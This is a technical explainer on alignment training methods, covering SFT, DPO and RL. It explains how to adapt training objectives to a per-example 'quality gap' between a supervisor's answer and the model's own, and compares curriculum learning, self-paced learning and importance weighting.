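# Adapting Training Objectives to Supervisor Quality on Each Example

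## What is supervisor quality, and how can training depend on it?

Alignment training turns a language model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. The model learns from examples, each with a signal from a supervisor, which can be a person who writes an answer, another model that writes one, or a judge who reads two answers and marks the better one. A supervisor's answer may be better than anything the model would have written for one prompt, but worse than what the model already produces for another. Standard methods mostly train on both in the same way. Adapting the objective to supervisor quality means estimating how good the supervisor's signal is on each example and using that estimate to change what training rewards.

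### How a model learns from a supervisor

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the work that follows pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement fine-tuning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model $\pi$ to imitate a supervisor's answers. The model gives a probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), and these multiply to give $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. SFT makes the supervisor's answer $y_s$ more probable by minimising $-\log \pi(y_s \mid x)$. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that most training methods of this kind compute the direction that makes an answer more likely, then multiply it by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is 1 for every token of every answer, so good and poor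 answers get the same weight, and quality is controlled only by choosing which answers go into the dataset.

Preference training starts from comparisons. A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with a mark on the preferred ("chosen") one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a rater who could not tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate. Developers often use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $r(x, y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

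$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by three points has about a 95% chance. Training sets the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so if a reward model added five points to every answer to some prompt, its predictions would stay the same. You therefore can't tell from a raw score whether an answer is good in absolute terms.

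Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. Its loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training and $\beta$ sets the scale. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. That can happen because the chosen answer becomes more likely, but it can also happen while both become less likely, so long as the rejected answer drops further. DPO does weight its examples: pairs that the model does not yet separate count for more. But this weight depends only on the probabilities in the formula, and it would be the same for two excellent answers as for two bad ones. *Statistical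 Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds that ranking pairs correctly does not by itself establish that the answers a model generates have improved.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer is scored. The scorer is often a reward model for open-ended requests. For mathematics or code it can be a verifier, a program that compares the answer with a known result or runs tests on it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes the now common group-based version, in which an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. This gives reinforcement learning a built-in comparison with the model's current level, which SFT and DPO lack.

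### The quality gap

The same comparison can be made for an answer that came from outside. Let $r$ be any quality score, whether from a reward model, a verifier or a human grader. The quality gap on a prompt $x$ is

$$g(x) = r(x, y_s) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

that is, the score of the supervisor's answer minus the average score of the model's own answers to the same prompt. It equals the advantage that the supervisor's answer would have had if the model had written it. Because both terms concern one prompt, the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores cancels out.

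A short calculation shows why the gap $g(x)$ is the natural quantity to use. Suppose training moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the model's probability onto the supervisor's answer and takes it proportionally from everything else the model might write. The model's average score on that prompt then changes by exactly $\varepsilon \cdot g(x)$, so imitation helps if the gap is positive and hurts if it is negative. The quality of the supervisor's answer affects this change only through the gap.

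With a verifier, the gap takes a simple form. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He et al., 2026) considers problems on which an answer scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a correct demonstration has a gap of $1 - p$, which is close to 1 on problems the model almost always fails and close to 0 on problems it almost always solves. An incorrect demonstration has a gap of $-p$, so it does the most damage on the problems the model is best at. Since $p$ is unknown, the method estimates it from the model's success rate over two attempts at each problem. This estimate is right on average but coarse. If the model solves a problem half the time, both attempts succeed in one case out of four, and the estimated gap is then 0 instead of 0.5.

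Real training does more than move probability onto one answer, because an update for one answer also changes the model's behaviour on similar ones. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy experiment that treats the number of bold section headings in an answer as its "quality". The model, a version of Llama with 3 billion parameters, initially wrote 5.9 headings on average. It wrote 24.6 after SFT on answers with nine headings, 4.4 after SFT on answers with three, and 2.9 after SFT on answers with two. The average rose when the training answers had more headings than the model's own and fell when they had fewer, but the size of the difference did not predict the size of the change, since a model imitating answers with nine headings should not end up writing about 25.

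The same team found the pattern with ordinary answers. They took a public preference dataset, removed the answers from stronger models, and trained two Llama models on the remaining chosen answers, all from models weaker than either. The smaller model's average over eight benchmarks fell from 57.8 to 54.0, while the 8-billion-parameter model's fell about twice as much, from 63.9 to 56.1. They also trained another 8-billion-parameter model on answers from a family of supervisors of different sizes, and SFT improved it only when the supervisor was stronger than the model. An answer that would teach a weak model something can therefore make a strong one worse, so whether a dataset is good depends on the model being trained.

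The gap between supervisor and model also depends on the measure of quality. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared recordings of human speakers, who served as the supervisor, with the output of the speech model to be trained. A speech recogniser made fewer errors on the recordings, but an automatic predictor of perceived quality gave them 4.07 and the model 4.36. There is no neutral way to decide which measure gives the correct sign of the gap.

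A positive gap does not guarantee a gain either. Wen and colleagues trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters on filtered solutions from a model more than a hundred times larger, and plain SFT lowered its score on a standard mathematics benchmark from 56.4% to 52.2%. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compared nine teacher models using only questions that all nine had answered correctly. The teachers' answers still differed in how much they helped a student, and the strongest teacher's answers were not always the most helpful. A verifier gives all those answers the same score and hence the same gap. The gap can therefore show that an answer is worth moving towards without showing whether the model can learn well from it.

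### A correct preference that makes the model worse

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear example of the problem in preference training. A preference pair contains one answer worth 8 out of 10 and one worth 6, and the label correctly prefers the 8. But the model being trained usually writes answers worth 9, so it gets worse if training makes the 8 more likely. By the arithmetic above, moving a fifth of its probability onto that answer lowers its average from 9 to 8.8.

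The same pair means something else to a weaker model:

| Model's usual score | Gap of the chosen answer (8) | Gap of the rejected answer (6) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +3 | +1 |
| 7 | +1 | −1 |
| 9 | −1 | −3 |

The obvious reading of the label, "more of this, less of that", is right for both answers only when training the model in the middle row. Even the rejected answer is better than the weakest model's usual work, so that model would benefit from imitating it rather than being trained away from it. Both answers are worse than what the strongest model usually produces, so imitating either would be harmful.

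This situation is common. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote roughly 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Anyone who aligned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on that dataset was mostly training it to prefer answers worse than its own.

However, the harm depends on whether training makes the chosen answer more likely. DPO raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, which it can do without making the chosen answer more likely. When Geng and colleagues applied DPO to the same weak pairs whose chosen answers had damaged both Llama models under SFT, the averages rose slightly, to 59.0 and 64.5. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with newer models. Imitating a weaker model's chosen answers left the student below its starting point,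 while preference training on weak pairs improved it. A negative gap on the chosen answer is therefore a clear warning for SFT, but for preference training it warns about only one possible effect of the loss, which is to make that answer more likely.

### Wrong labels and mediocre answers

The label on the 8-and-6 pair is correct, so the pair isn't noisy data. If the label had wrongly marked the 6 as better than the 8, the remedy would be better raters, or a loss that allows for some share of labels being reversed. But even a perfect rater would label this pair the same way. The problem is in the answers, and it is a problem only relative to this particular model.

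Confusing the two leads to bad fixes. Reversing the label on the 8-and-6 pair would train a model that writes 9s to prefer the 6. Geng and colleagues tested a version of this as a control. They paired a model's own answers with those of a weaker sibling model and trained it to prefer the weaker ones. Its average score fell by 0.7 points, whereas training it to prefer its own answers had raised the average by 0.4.

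Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, separate the two faults and study only answer quality. They also explain why a poor chosen answer should matter more than a good rejected one. A model can phrase a good answer in many ways, so suppressing one of them does little harm. But probabilities sum to one, so making a poor chosen answer more likely takes probability away from better answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) supports this with theory and experiments across several tasks, which show that performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen answers and comparatively little on that of the rejected ones.

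### What training can do with an estimated gap

Training can use an estimate of the gap in four ways: to change the example's weight, drop the example, switch to another loss, or lower the answer's likelihood.

Changing the weight of each example is the mildest option. Wen and colleagues multiply the SFT loss on each demonstration by their estimate of $1 - p$, so that training concentrates on problems the model still fails. With these weights, the 1.7-billion-parameter model that plain SFT had damaged reached 57.4%, a point above its starting score. A weight between 0 and 1 can only weaken the push towards an answer, not reverse it, so this method suits demonstrations known to be correct.

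Morimura and colleagues drop pairs from the dataset before each pass through it. The model writes an answer to every prompt, and a reward model scores both that answer and the chosen one. If the model's answer scores higher, they remove the pair permanently. On dialogues about helpfulness, GPT-4o preferred the resulting model to its starting point 62.8% of the time, compared with 54.3% after ordinary DPO. The method uses a single sampled answer to estimate the model's average quality, so some close cases depend on chance. Dropping a pair also discards any useful information in the contrast between its two answers.

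Switching the loss keeps the example but uses it differently. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies DPO when the two answers in a pair differ clearly in score and SFT on the chosen answer when their scores are nearly equal. This choice depends on the margin between the two answers, not on how good the model's own answers are. If a pair scored 8 and 7.8, a model whose own answers score 9 would be trained to imitate the 8, which is worse than what it already writes. A rule based on the quality gap between the chosen answer and the model's own would use SFT only when the chosen answer is better.

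The most drastic response is to make the supervisor's answer less likely. For the model that writes 9s, training would lower the probability of both the 8 and the 6, with a larger reduction for the 6. One of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' anchored losses does this. The lost probability moves to other answers, but the pair contains no information about which ones, so the method relies on the model's remaining answers being better.

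In Wang and colleagues' terms, weighting an example scales the coefficient on the supervisor's answer, dropping the example sets the coefficient to zero, pushing the answer down makes it negative, and switching the loss replaces the rule that computes it. An error in the estimated gap does more harm as the method moves from weighting to dropping to pushing down, because a weight that is too low wastes part of a good example, while a wrong sign trains the model away from it.

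D'Oosterlinck and colleagues selected one loss for a whole dataset, based on whether its chosen answers were generally better or worse than the model's. Real datasets contain both kinds, and the researchers suggested, as future work, choosing the loss separately for each preference pair, using an off-the-shelf reward model to score the pairs before training. This brief suggestion leaves several problems unresolved. If the answers in a pair score 8 and 6, choosing the loss still requires scores for the model's own answers to that prompt. Scores taken before training also go out of date. If the model's answers improve from 7 to 9 during training, an answer that scores 8 starts out better than what the model produces but is worse by the end. The reward model, including any biases it has, would determine which of the supervisor's answers the model learns to give and which it learns to avoid.

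## What do curriculum and self-paced learning adjust?

Curriculum learning and self-paced learning adjust when a model trains on each example, and in some versions whether it trains on the example. They sort examples by difficulty, which is often easier to measure than a supervisor's quality because training already computes a loss for every example. However, a supervisor's best answers can have the same high loss as its worst ones.

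### Curriculum learning

In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) proposed training a model on easy examples first and gradually adding harder ones, as schools do. They define a curriculum as a sequence of weights. At stage $t$, each example $z$ has a weight $W_t(z)$ between 0 and 1, and training draws examples with probability proportional to $W_t(z)P(z)$, where $P$ is the distribution of the full dataset. From one stage to the next, no weight decreases and the mix of examples grows more varied. At the last stage every weight equals 1, so the worst answer in the dataset has the same weight as the best.

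The definition does not specify what makes an example easy, and in the experiments the researchers decided this themselves. In one, a network learned to sort images into rectangles, ellipses and triangles. It trained first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, then on the full range of shapes. Test errors were lowest when the network spent half of the 256 passes allowed on the simple shapes. A network trained on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra images alone do not explain the gain.

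In another experiment, "easy" meant free of noise. The researchers generated points from two overlapping classes, so they knew the best possible boundary and could count a point as noisy if it fell on the wrong side. A classifier trained only on clean points had an error rate of 16.3% on new data, compared with 17.1% without this filter. "Easy" therefore covered both simple examples and correctly labelled ones, but an example can be correctly labelled without being simple, as when a supervisor answers a hard question correctly.

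### Self-paced learning

People often cannot rank a dataset by difficulty, and what is easy for a person may not be easy for an algorithm. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010), in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models*, therefore used the model's own loss. Let $L_i(w)$ be the loss on example $i$ when the model has parameters $w$, and let $v_i$ be 1 if training includes the example and 0 if it does not. Leaving aside a regularisation term that does not affect the choice of examples, training minimises

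$$\sum_i v_i L_i(w) - \lambda \sum_i v_i$$

over both $w$ and the $v_i$. The second term rewards the inclusion of examples. Without it, the lowest possible value would come from leaving everything out.

With $w$ fixed, the two sums combine into $\sum_i v_i (L_i - \lambda)$, so each $v_i$ can be chosen separately. Including an example adds $L_i - \lambda$ to the total and leaving it out adds 0, so the minimum has $v_i = 1$ when $L_i < \lambda$ and $v_i = 0$ when $L_i > \lambda$. Allowing fractional values of $v_i$ doesn't change this solution, because each term is linear in $v_i$ and reaches its minimum at 0 or 1.

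With three examples and $\lambda = 1$, the rule works like this:

| Loss $L_i$ | $L_i - \lambda$ | $v_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

The total is −0.9, and including the third example would raise it to 0.6. If the three examples' losses are a language model's averages per token, the model gives the tokens of the three answers typical probabilities of 82%, 41% and 8%.

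Training alternates between choosing examples and updating the model, and the threshold $\lambda$ rises over time. Kumar and colleagues started with more than half the data and multiplied the threshold by 1.3 each round until every example was included. A threshold that started at 1 would pass 2.5 in the fifth round. On a task of classifying DNA sequences for five proteins, the method changed the test error by less than a percentage point for four of them. For the fifth, where ordinary training tended to settle on a poor solution, the error fell from 35.4% to 30.8%.

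When the threshold $\lambda$ is fixed, substituting the best $v_i$ into the objective makes each example contribute $\min(L_i, \lambda)$, minus a constant. The rule therefore caps each example's loss at $\lambda$, and fitting an example even worse once its loss is above the cap does not increase the objective. Liu, Ma and colleagues proved a general form of this result in *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory* (2018). Softer versions allow weights between 0 and 1 that never rise as the loss rises, and *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (2017) presents such weights as protection against very noisy outliers.

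### What a high loss can mean

Suppose the third example is a supervisor's answer to a question about the dose of a medicine. The supervisor may have typed the wrong number. Or the number may be right but depend on a long calculation that the model cannot yet do, or on a guideline published after the model's pretraining data ended.

Training should drop the typing error, perhaps postpone the calculation, and keep the new guideline, which the model needs to learn. But the loss can be 2.5 in all three cases, and the rule then sets $v_i = 0$ for all of them. The loss, $-\log \pi(y_s \mid x)$, measures only how unlikely the supervisor's answer is under the model, whether that answer is better or worse than what the model would probably write.

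The quality gap separates these cases. For correct demonstrations, it is largest on problems the model nearly always fails, where a good supervisor has the most to teach. The model's loss is often high on these problems, so the weights that Wen and colleagues derived from the gap rise where self-paced weights tend to fall to zero.

A low loss is ambiguous too. If a supervisor repeats a common mistake that the model also makes, the loss is low, so the self-paced rule includes the answer from the first round and training reinforces the mistake. Filters that keep only the labels a model already trusts can favour easy examples in the same way.

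Raising $\lambda$ until all the data is included eventually lets in the typing error along with the new guideline, and stopping the increase early keeps both out, so neither solves the problem. *Self-Paced Curriculum Learning* points out that a fixed curriculum ignores feedback from the learner, while self-paced learning has no way to use prior knowledge. A supervisor's track record on similar questions would be one example of such knowledge.

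### Does the order matter?

In the largest controlled test, *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classification models on four datasets. They scored an image's difficulty by how consistently models trained without that image predicted its label. On two of the datasets, they tried 180 schedules for enlarging the training set. They ran each schedule three times in each of three orders: easy images first, hard images first, and random.

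Many schedules beat the average result of ordinary training. But picking the best of 180 schedules favors lucky runs, so the researchers compared it with the best of 180 groups of three ordinary training runs. Against this baseline, no schedule or example order gave a statistically significant gain.

Easy-first training did help when training was very short (1,760 or 352 steps instead of 35,200) and when the researchers randomly permuted between 20% and 80% of the labels. At noise levels of 20% and 60%, the best schedules effectively never used the noisy examples, so the benefit came more from filtering than from order. Random permutation also makes wrong labels easier to filter out than a real supervisor's errors would be, because most of the labels that look surprising really are wrong.

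For language models, the best order of training examples varies with the model and the task. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 mathematics examples in different orders. When the examples were sorted by number of reasoning steps, Llama3.1-8B scored 70.9% on grade-school problems with the hardest first, 60.4% with the easiest first and 62.5% with a random order. On competition problems, easiest-first scored highest at 21.9%, followed by hardest-first at 20.3% and random at 18.6%. Each test had only 512 problems, so chance could account for much of the difference on the competition problems, but not for the ten-point difference between hardest-first and easiest-first on the grade-school problems.

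Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation. They compared schedules for SFT on three tasks, with these accuracies:

| Schedule | Sudoku | Synthetic maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 20.5% | 35.0% | 58.0% |
| Half easy to hard, half random | 19.0% | 39.0% | 58.2% |
| Random | 16.4% | 35.3% | 60.7% |
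| Adaptive | 23.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% |

A strict curriculum ends with only the hardest examples, so it works if training on these also keeps the model good at the easier ones. Ding and Ye measure this with gradients, the directions in which training moves the parameters. If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients for difficulty levels $i$ and $j$, the ratio $g_i^\top g_j / g_i^\top g_i$ estimates how much a step on level $j$ lowers the loss on level $i$, compared with a step on level $i$. Transfer from hard to easy examples was strong for Sudoku and much weaker for the other two tasks. Their adaptive schedule uses the ratio to decide how many easier examples to bring back. A reinforcement-learning study, *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), fits this account. In that study, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy training each favoured the difficulty they ended on, and neither matched uniform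 mixing overall.

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, researchers usually measure difficulty by the model's success rate instead of its loss. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average across attempts and the model learns nothing from the problem. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only easy, only medium or only hard coding problems. Medium problems gave comparable or better overall results, while training on hard ones progressed much more slowly because successes were rare. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) found that moving from medium to moderately harder problems during training helped, but moving to even harder ones reduced performance. However, according to *CircuitLens* (2026), selecting for intermediate difficulty can do worse than random selection on the hardest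 test problems.

A success rate avoids the ambiguity of a high loss because it doesn't depend on a supervisor's answer, which could be wrong. But it also marks problems the model always fails as useless, even though a correct demonstration of one has a quality gap close to 1.

### Dropping difficult preference pairs

Preference training provides the strongest case for leaving out difficult examples. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a preference dataset in half, trained a model on each half with DPO, and measured its loss on the pairs in the other half. They repeated this three times, averaged the losses, and trained the final model only on the pairs with the lowest averages. Training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% under ordinary DPO to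 27.1%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 18.2% to 24.9%. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them by difficulty, so the gain came mainly from excluding the difficult pairs.

The researchers then asked why the difficult pairs did harm. On a smaller dataset, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. This did not help, as it should have if most of those labels were wrong. A minority could still be wrong, since reversing all the labels also spoils the correct ones. The researchers also trained models of three sizes and found that the best share of the data to use grew from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for one with 14 billion. If mediocre chosen answers had been the main problem, the stronger model should have done best with a smaller share of the pairs. The trend therefore supports their view that the difficult pairs exceeded the models'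 capacity, although the researchers relied on a reward model to judge the answers.

Selecting pairs before training ignores how their difficulty changes as the model learns. Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced SamS, a small scheduler network that chooses 32 pairs from each batch of 64 during training. It learns to predict a two-part reward from the language model's internal activations on each pair. One part is the fall in average DPO loss from one batch to the next. The other is higher for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin but whose chosen answer it still gives a low probability. SamS therefore avoids pairs with a high DPO loss but favours those whose chosen answer has a high SFT loss.

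A Mistral model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 33.6% with SamS, compared with 26.8% with ordinary DPO and 25.2% when it trained on a random half of each batch, so the choice of pairs mattered, not just their number. The gains were smaller for Llama 3, from 40.3% to 42.2%, and for Gemma 2, from 70.4% to 70.8%. The researchers acknowledge that scheduling helps less when good pairs are plentiful. On the Llama model, SamS roughly matched Gao and colleagues' method without spending hours training extra models to measure difficulty, and combining the two methods raised the win rate to 46.5%.

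In these experiments, each model wrote five answers to a prompt, and a reward model marked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. The chosen answer was therefore better than the model's usual answer, at least by the reward model's scores. The results show that scheduling can help with such pairs, but not whether it helps when the supervisor's chosen answers are worse than the model's own. A separate test did include bad supervision by reversing 20% of the labels. This reduced accuracy at ranking new pairs less with SamS (from 67% to 64%) than with DPO (from about 64% to 58%).

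### Measuring difficulty and quality separately

Wu (2026), in the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs*, lists quality and difficulty as separate properties of training data. With an estimate of each, the cases that a loss-based rule confuses fall into different cells:

| | Low loss | High loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive gap** | Safe to imitate, but little left to learn | Most to gain, perhaps after easier examples |
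| **Negative gap** | Often a weakness the model shares; a loss-based rule trains on it first | A loss-based rule drops it, rightly |

A small change lets the self-paced objective use both the loss and the quality gap. If including an example earns a bonus of $c \cdot g_i$, where $g_i$ is its quality gap and $c$ is a constant, the same derivation gives $v_i = 1$ when $L_i < \lambda + c \cdot g_i$. With $\lambda = 1$, $c = 2$ and a problem the model solves 10% of the time, a wrong answer has a gap of −0.1 and is included if its loss is below 0.8, while a correct answer has a gap of 0.9 and is included if its loss is below 2.8. At a loss of 2.5, the rule now drops the typing error and keeps the long calculation and the new guideline.

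Difficulty can then determine when the model trains on an example. A developer could postpone the calculation until the model solves simpler versions, and measure difficulty again as training goes on. But permanently preferring easy examples does harm that may not show up immediately. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) found that SFT on the shortest solutions, which were closest to the model's own writing, raised mathematics scores faster than SFT on a random selection. After reinforcement learning, however, the models trained on short solutions were significantly worse, so a developer who compared the models straight after SFT would have chosen the wrong data.

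The new guideline remains the hardest case. A verifier that already has the correct dose would give the supervisor's answer the highest score. A reward model trained on older judgements might instead score the language model's outdated dose higher. The estimated gap would then be negative, and the revised rule would reject the guideline even more strongly than the original rule did.

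## What do importance weights correct, and when do they have an effect?

Importance weights correct for training data that comes from a different distribution than the one the model should learn. They change how much each example's loss counts, whereas a curriculum changes when the model sees the example. In the classical form, the weight depends only on how common each kind of example is, not on the quality of the answer. A developer can make the weights reflect quality by using a quality score to define the target distribution. Even then, the weights can lose their effect in a network large enough to fit every example.

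### Correcting for the wrong distribution

Suppose an example $z$ has probability $p(z)$ in the training data and $q(z)$ in the setting where people will use the model. Multiplying each loss by the ratio $q(z)/p(z)$ turns an average over the training data into an average under $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,L(z)\right] = \sum_z p(z)\,\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,L(z) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[L(z)]$$

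If 90 of 100 training questions are about programming and 10 are about medicine, but users ask about both equally often, importance weighting gives each programming question a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each medical question a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Each topic then supplies half of the total weight. The weights depend only on topic, so a medical answer with the wrong dose also gets a weight of 5. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, describe importance weighting as a standard tool for unbalanced classes, for moving a model to a new domain and for reinforcement learning on old data.

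The correction makes the average less precise. If losses vary independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the plain average of $n$ of them has variance $\sigma^2/n$, while a weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. Setting these equal and solving for $n$ gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would be just as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

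Four examples with weights 1, 1, 1 and 7 have an effective sample size of 100/52, or about 1.9. The 100 programming and medical questions have an effective sample size of only 36. The more the two distributions differ, the more the average depends on a few heavily weighted examples, which increases its variance. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this high variance as a known weakness of importance weighting.

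### Turning a quality score into a weight

To bring in quality, let $\mu(y \mid x)$ be the data policy, meaning the probability that whoever supplies the answers writes $y$ in reply to $x$. The goal is a model $\pi$ that earns a high average reward but stays close to $\mu$:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

The KL divergence, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(\pi/\mu)]$, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The solution is

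$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\mu(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)\big]$$

where the normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for $r$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

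Training can then imitate $\pi^*$. The dataset contains answers from $\mu$ instead, so the classical ratio applies, and the weight on each answer is

$$w(x,y) = \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The result is SFT with each answer's loss multiplied by $w$. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF in an SFT Way*, used this method instead of reinforcement learning and reported average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness 7.16% above DPO's. They first had to change their training data because the reward model often scored the chosen answer in the original dataset below the rejected one, which would have given the worse answer the larger weight.

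The normaliser is hard to compute because it averages over every answer that $\mu$ might give. Du and colleagues estimate it from the answers in the current training batch, scoring each as a reply to the given prompt and multiplying by its probability under the reference model. Answers written for other prompts usually have a tiny probability under this prompt, so the prompt's own answer can dominate the estimate. When it does, its reward appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, and the weight no longer depends on quality. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces rewards with quantiles, so that an answer better than 80% of the reference model's answers scores 0.8. Quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the normaliser is exactly $\beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$, or about 1.72 when $\beta = 1$, though each quantile still has to be estimated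 from a sample of answers.

A simpler option is to replace $Z(x)$ with $\exp(\bar r(x)/\beta)$, where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the model's own answers. The weight then depends only on the quality gap $g(x)$:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \bar r(x)}{\beta}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{g(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

This replacement is a choice that generally changes the weights. Even if the model had written the data itself, the new weights would be too large whenever its answers' scores vary, because the exponential of an average is then smaller than the average of the exponentials. If half its answers to a prompt score 7 and half score 9, and $\beta = 1$, an answer scoring 9 has an exact weight of 1.76 but a gap-based weight of 2.72. All weights on that prompt grow by the same factor, so the balance between its answers is unchanged, but the prompt now counts for more than one on which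 the model's answers all score 8. With a supervisor's data, the replacement also means that each answer is compared with the model's answers instead of the supervisor's other answers.

The closest precedent comes from training simulated characters to move. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) weights each action by $\exp((\text{return} - \text{baseline})/\beta)$, where the baseline is the average return of the policies that produced the data. Any baseline would cancel with the exact normaliser, but the paper omits the normaliser when fitting the new policy, and the baseline mattered a great deal in its experiments.

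The choice of $\beta$ decides how sharply the weights separate good answers from bad ones. For four examples with gaps of +3, +1, −1 and −3, the weights are:

| $\beta$ | Gap +3 | Gap +1 | Gap −1 | Gap −3 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.09 | 2.72 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 1.65 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.82 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 3.4 |

A small $\beta$ gives the worst answer almost no weight, but it also reduces the effective sample size to little more than one example. A large $\beta$ keeps most of the data, including the bad answers. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights because very large weights can make training unstable.

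All of these weights are positive, so even an answer with a gap of −3 pulls the model towards it. For the model that usually writes 9s, a supervisor's answer worth 8 gets a weight of 0.37 when $\beta = 1$, so the model still learns to write more 8s, but more slowly. Du and colleagues rule out negative weights to keep training stable, which doesn't justify imitating a bad answer. With a negative weight, the loss could fall without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero.

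The harm done by a small positive weight depends on which other answers the dataset contains for the same prompt. If a supervisor gives two answers equally often, with gaps of +1 and −1, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives them probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the dataset contains only the worse answer, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 100%, whether its weight is 2.72 or 0.05.

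### Why weights fade in large networks

Image classifiers usually train on data of this second kind, with one label per image. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights changed how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, Byrd and Lipton no longer found a clear relation between the weights and the predictions. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that had the same weights but different random starting points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because each label behind the 82% figure was a majority vote over nine runs, which removes some chance variation.

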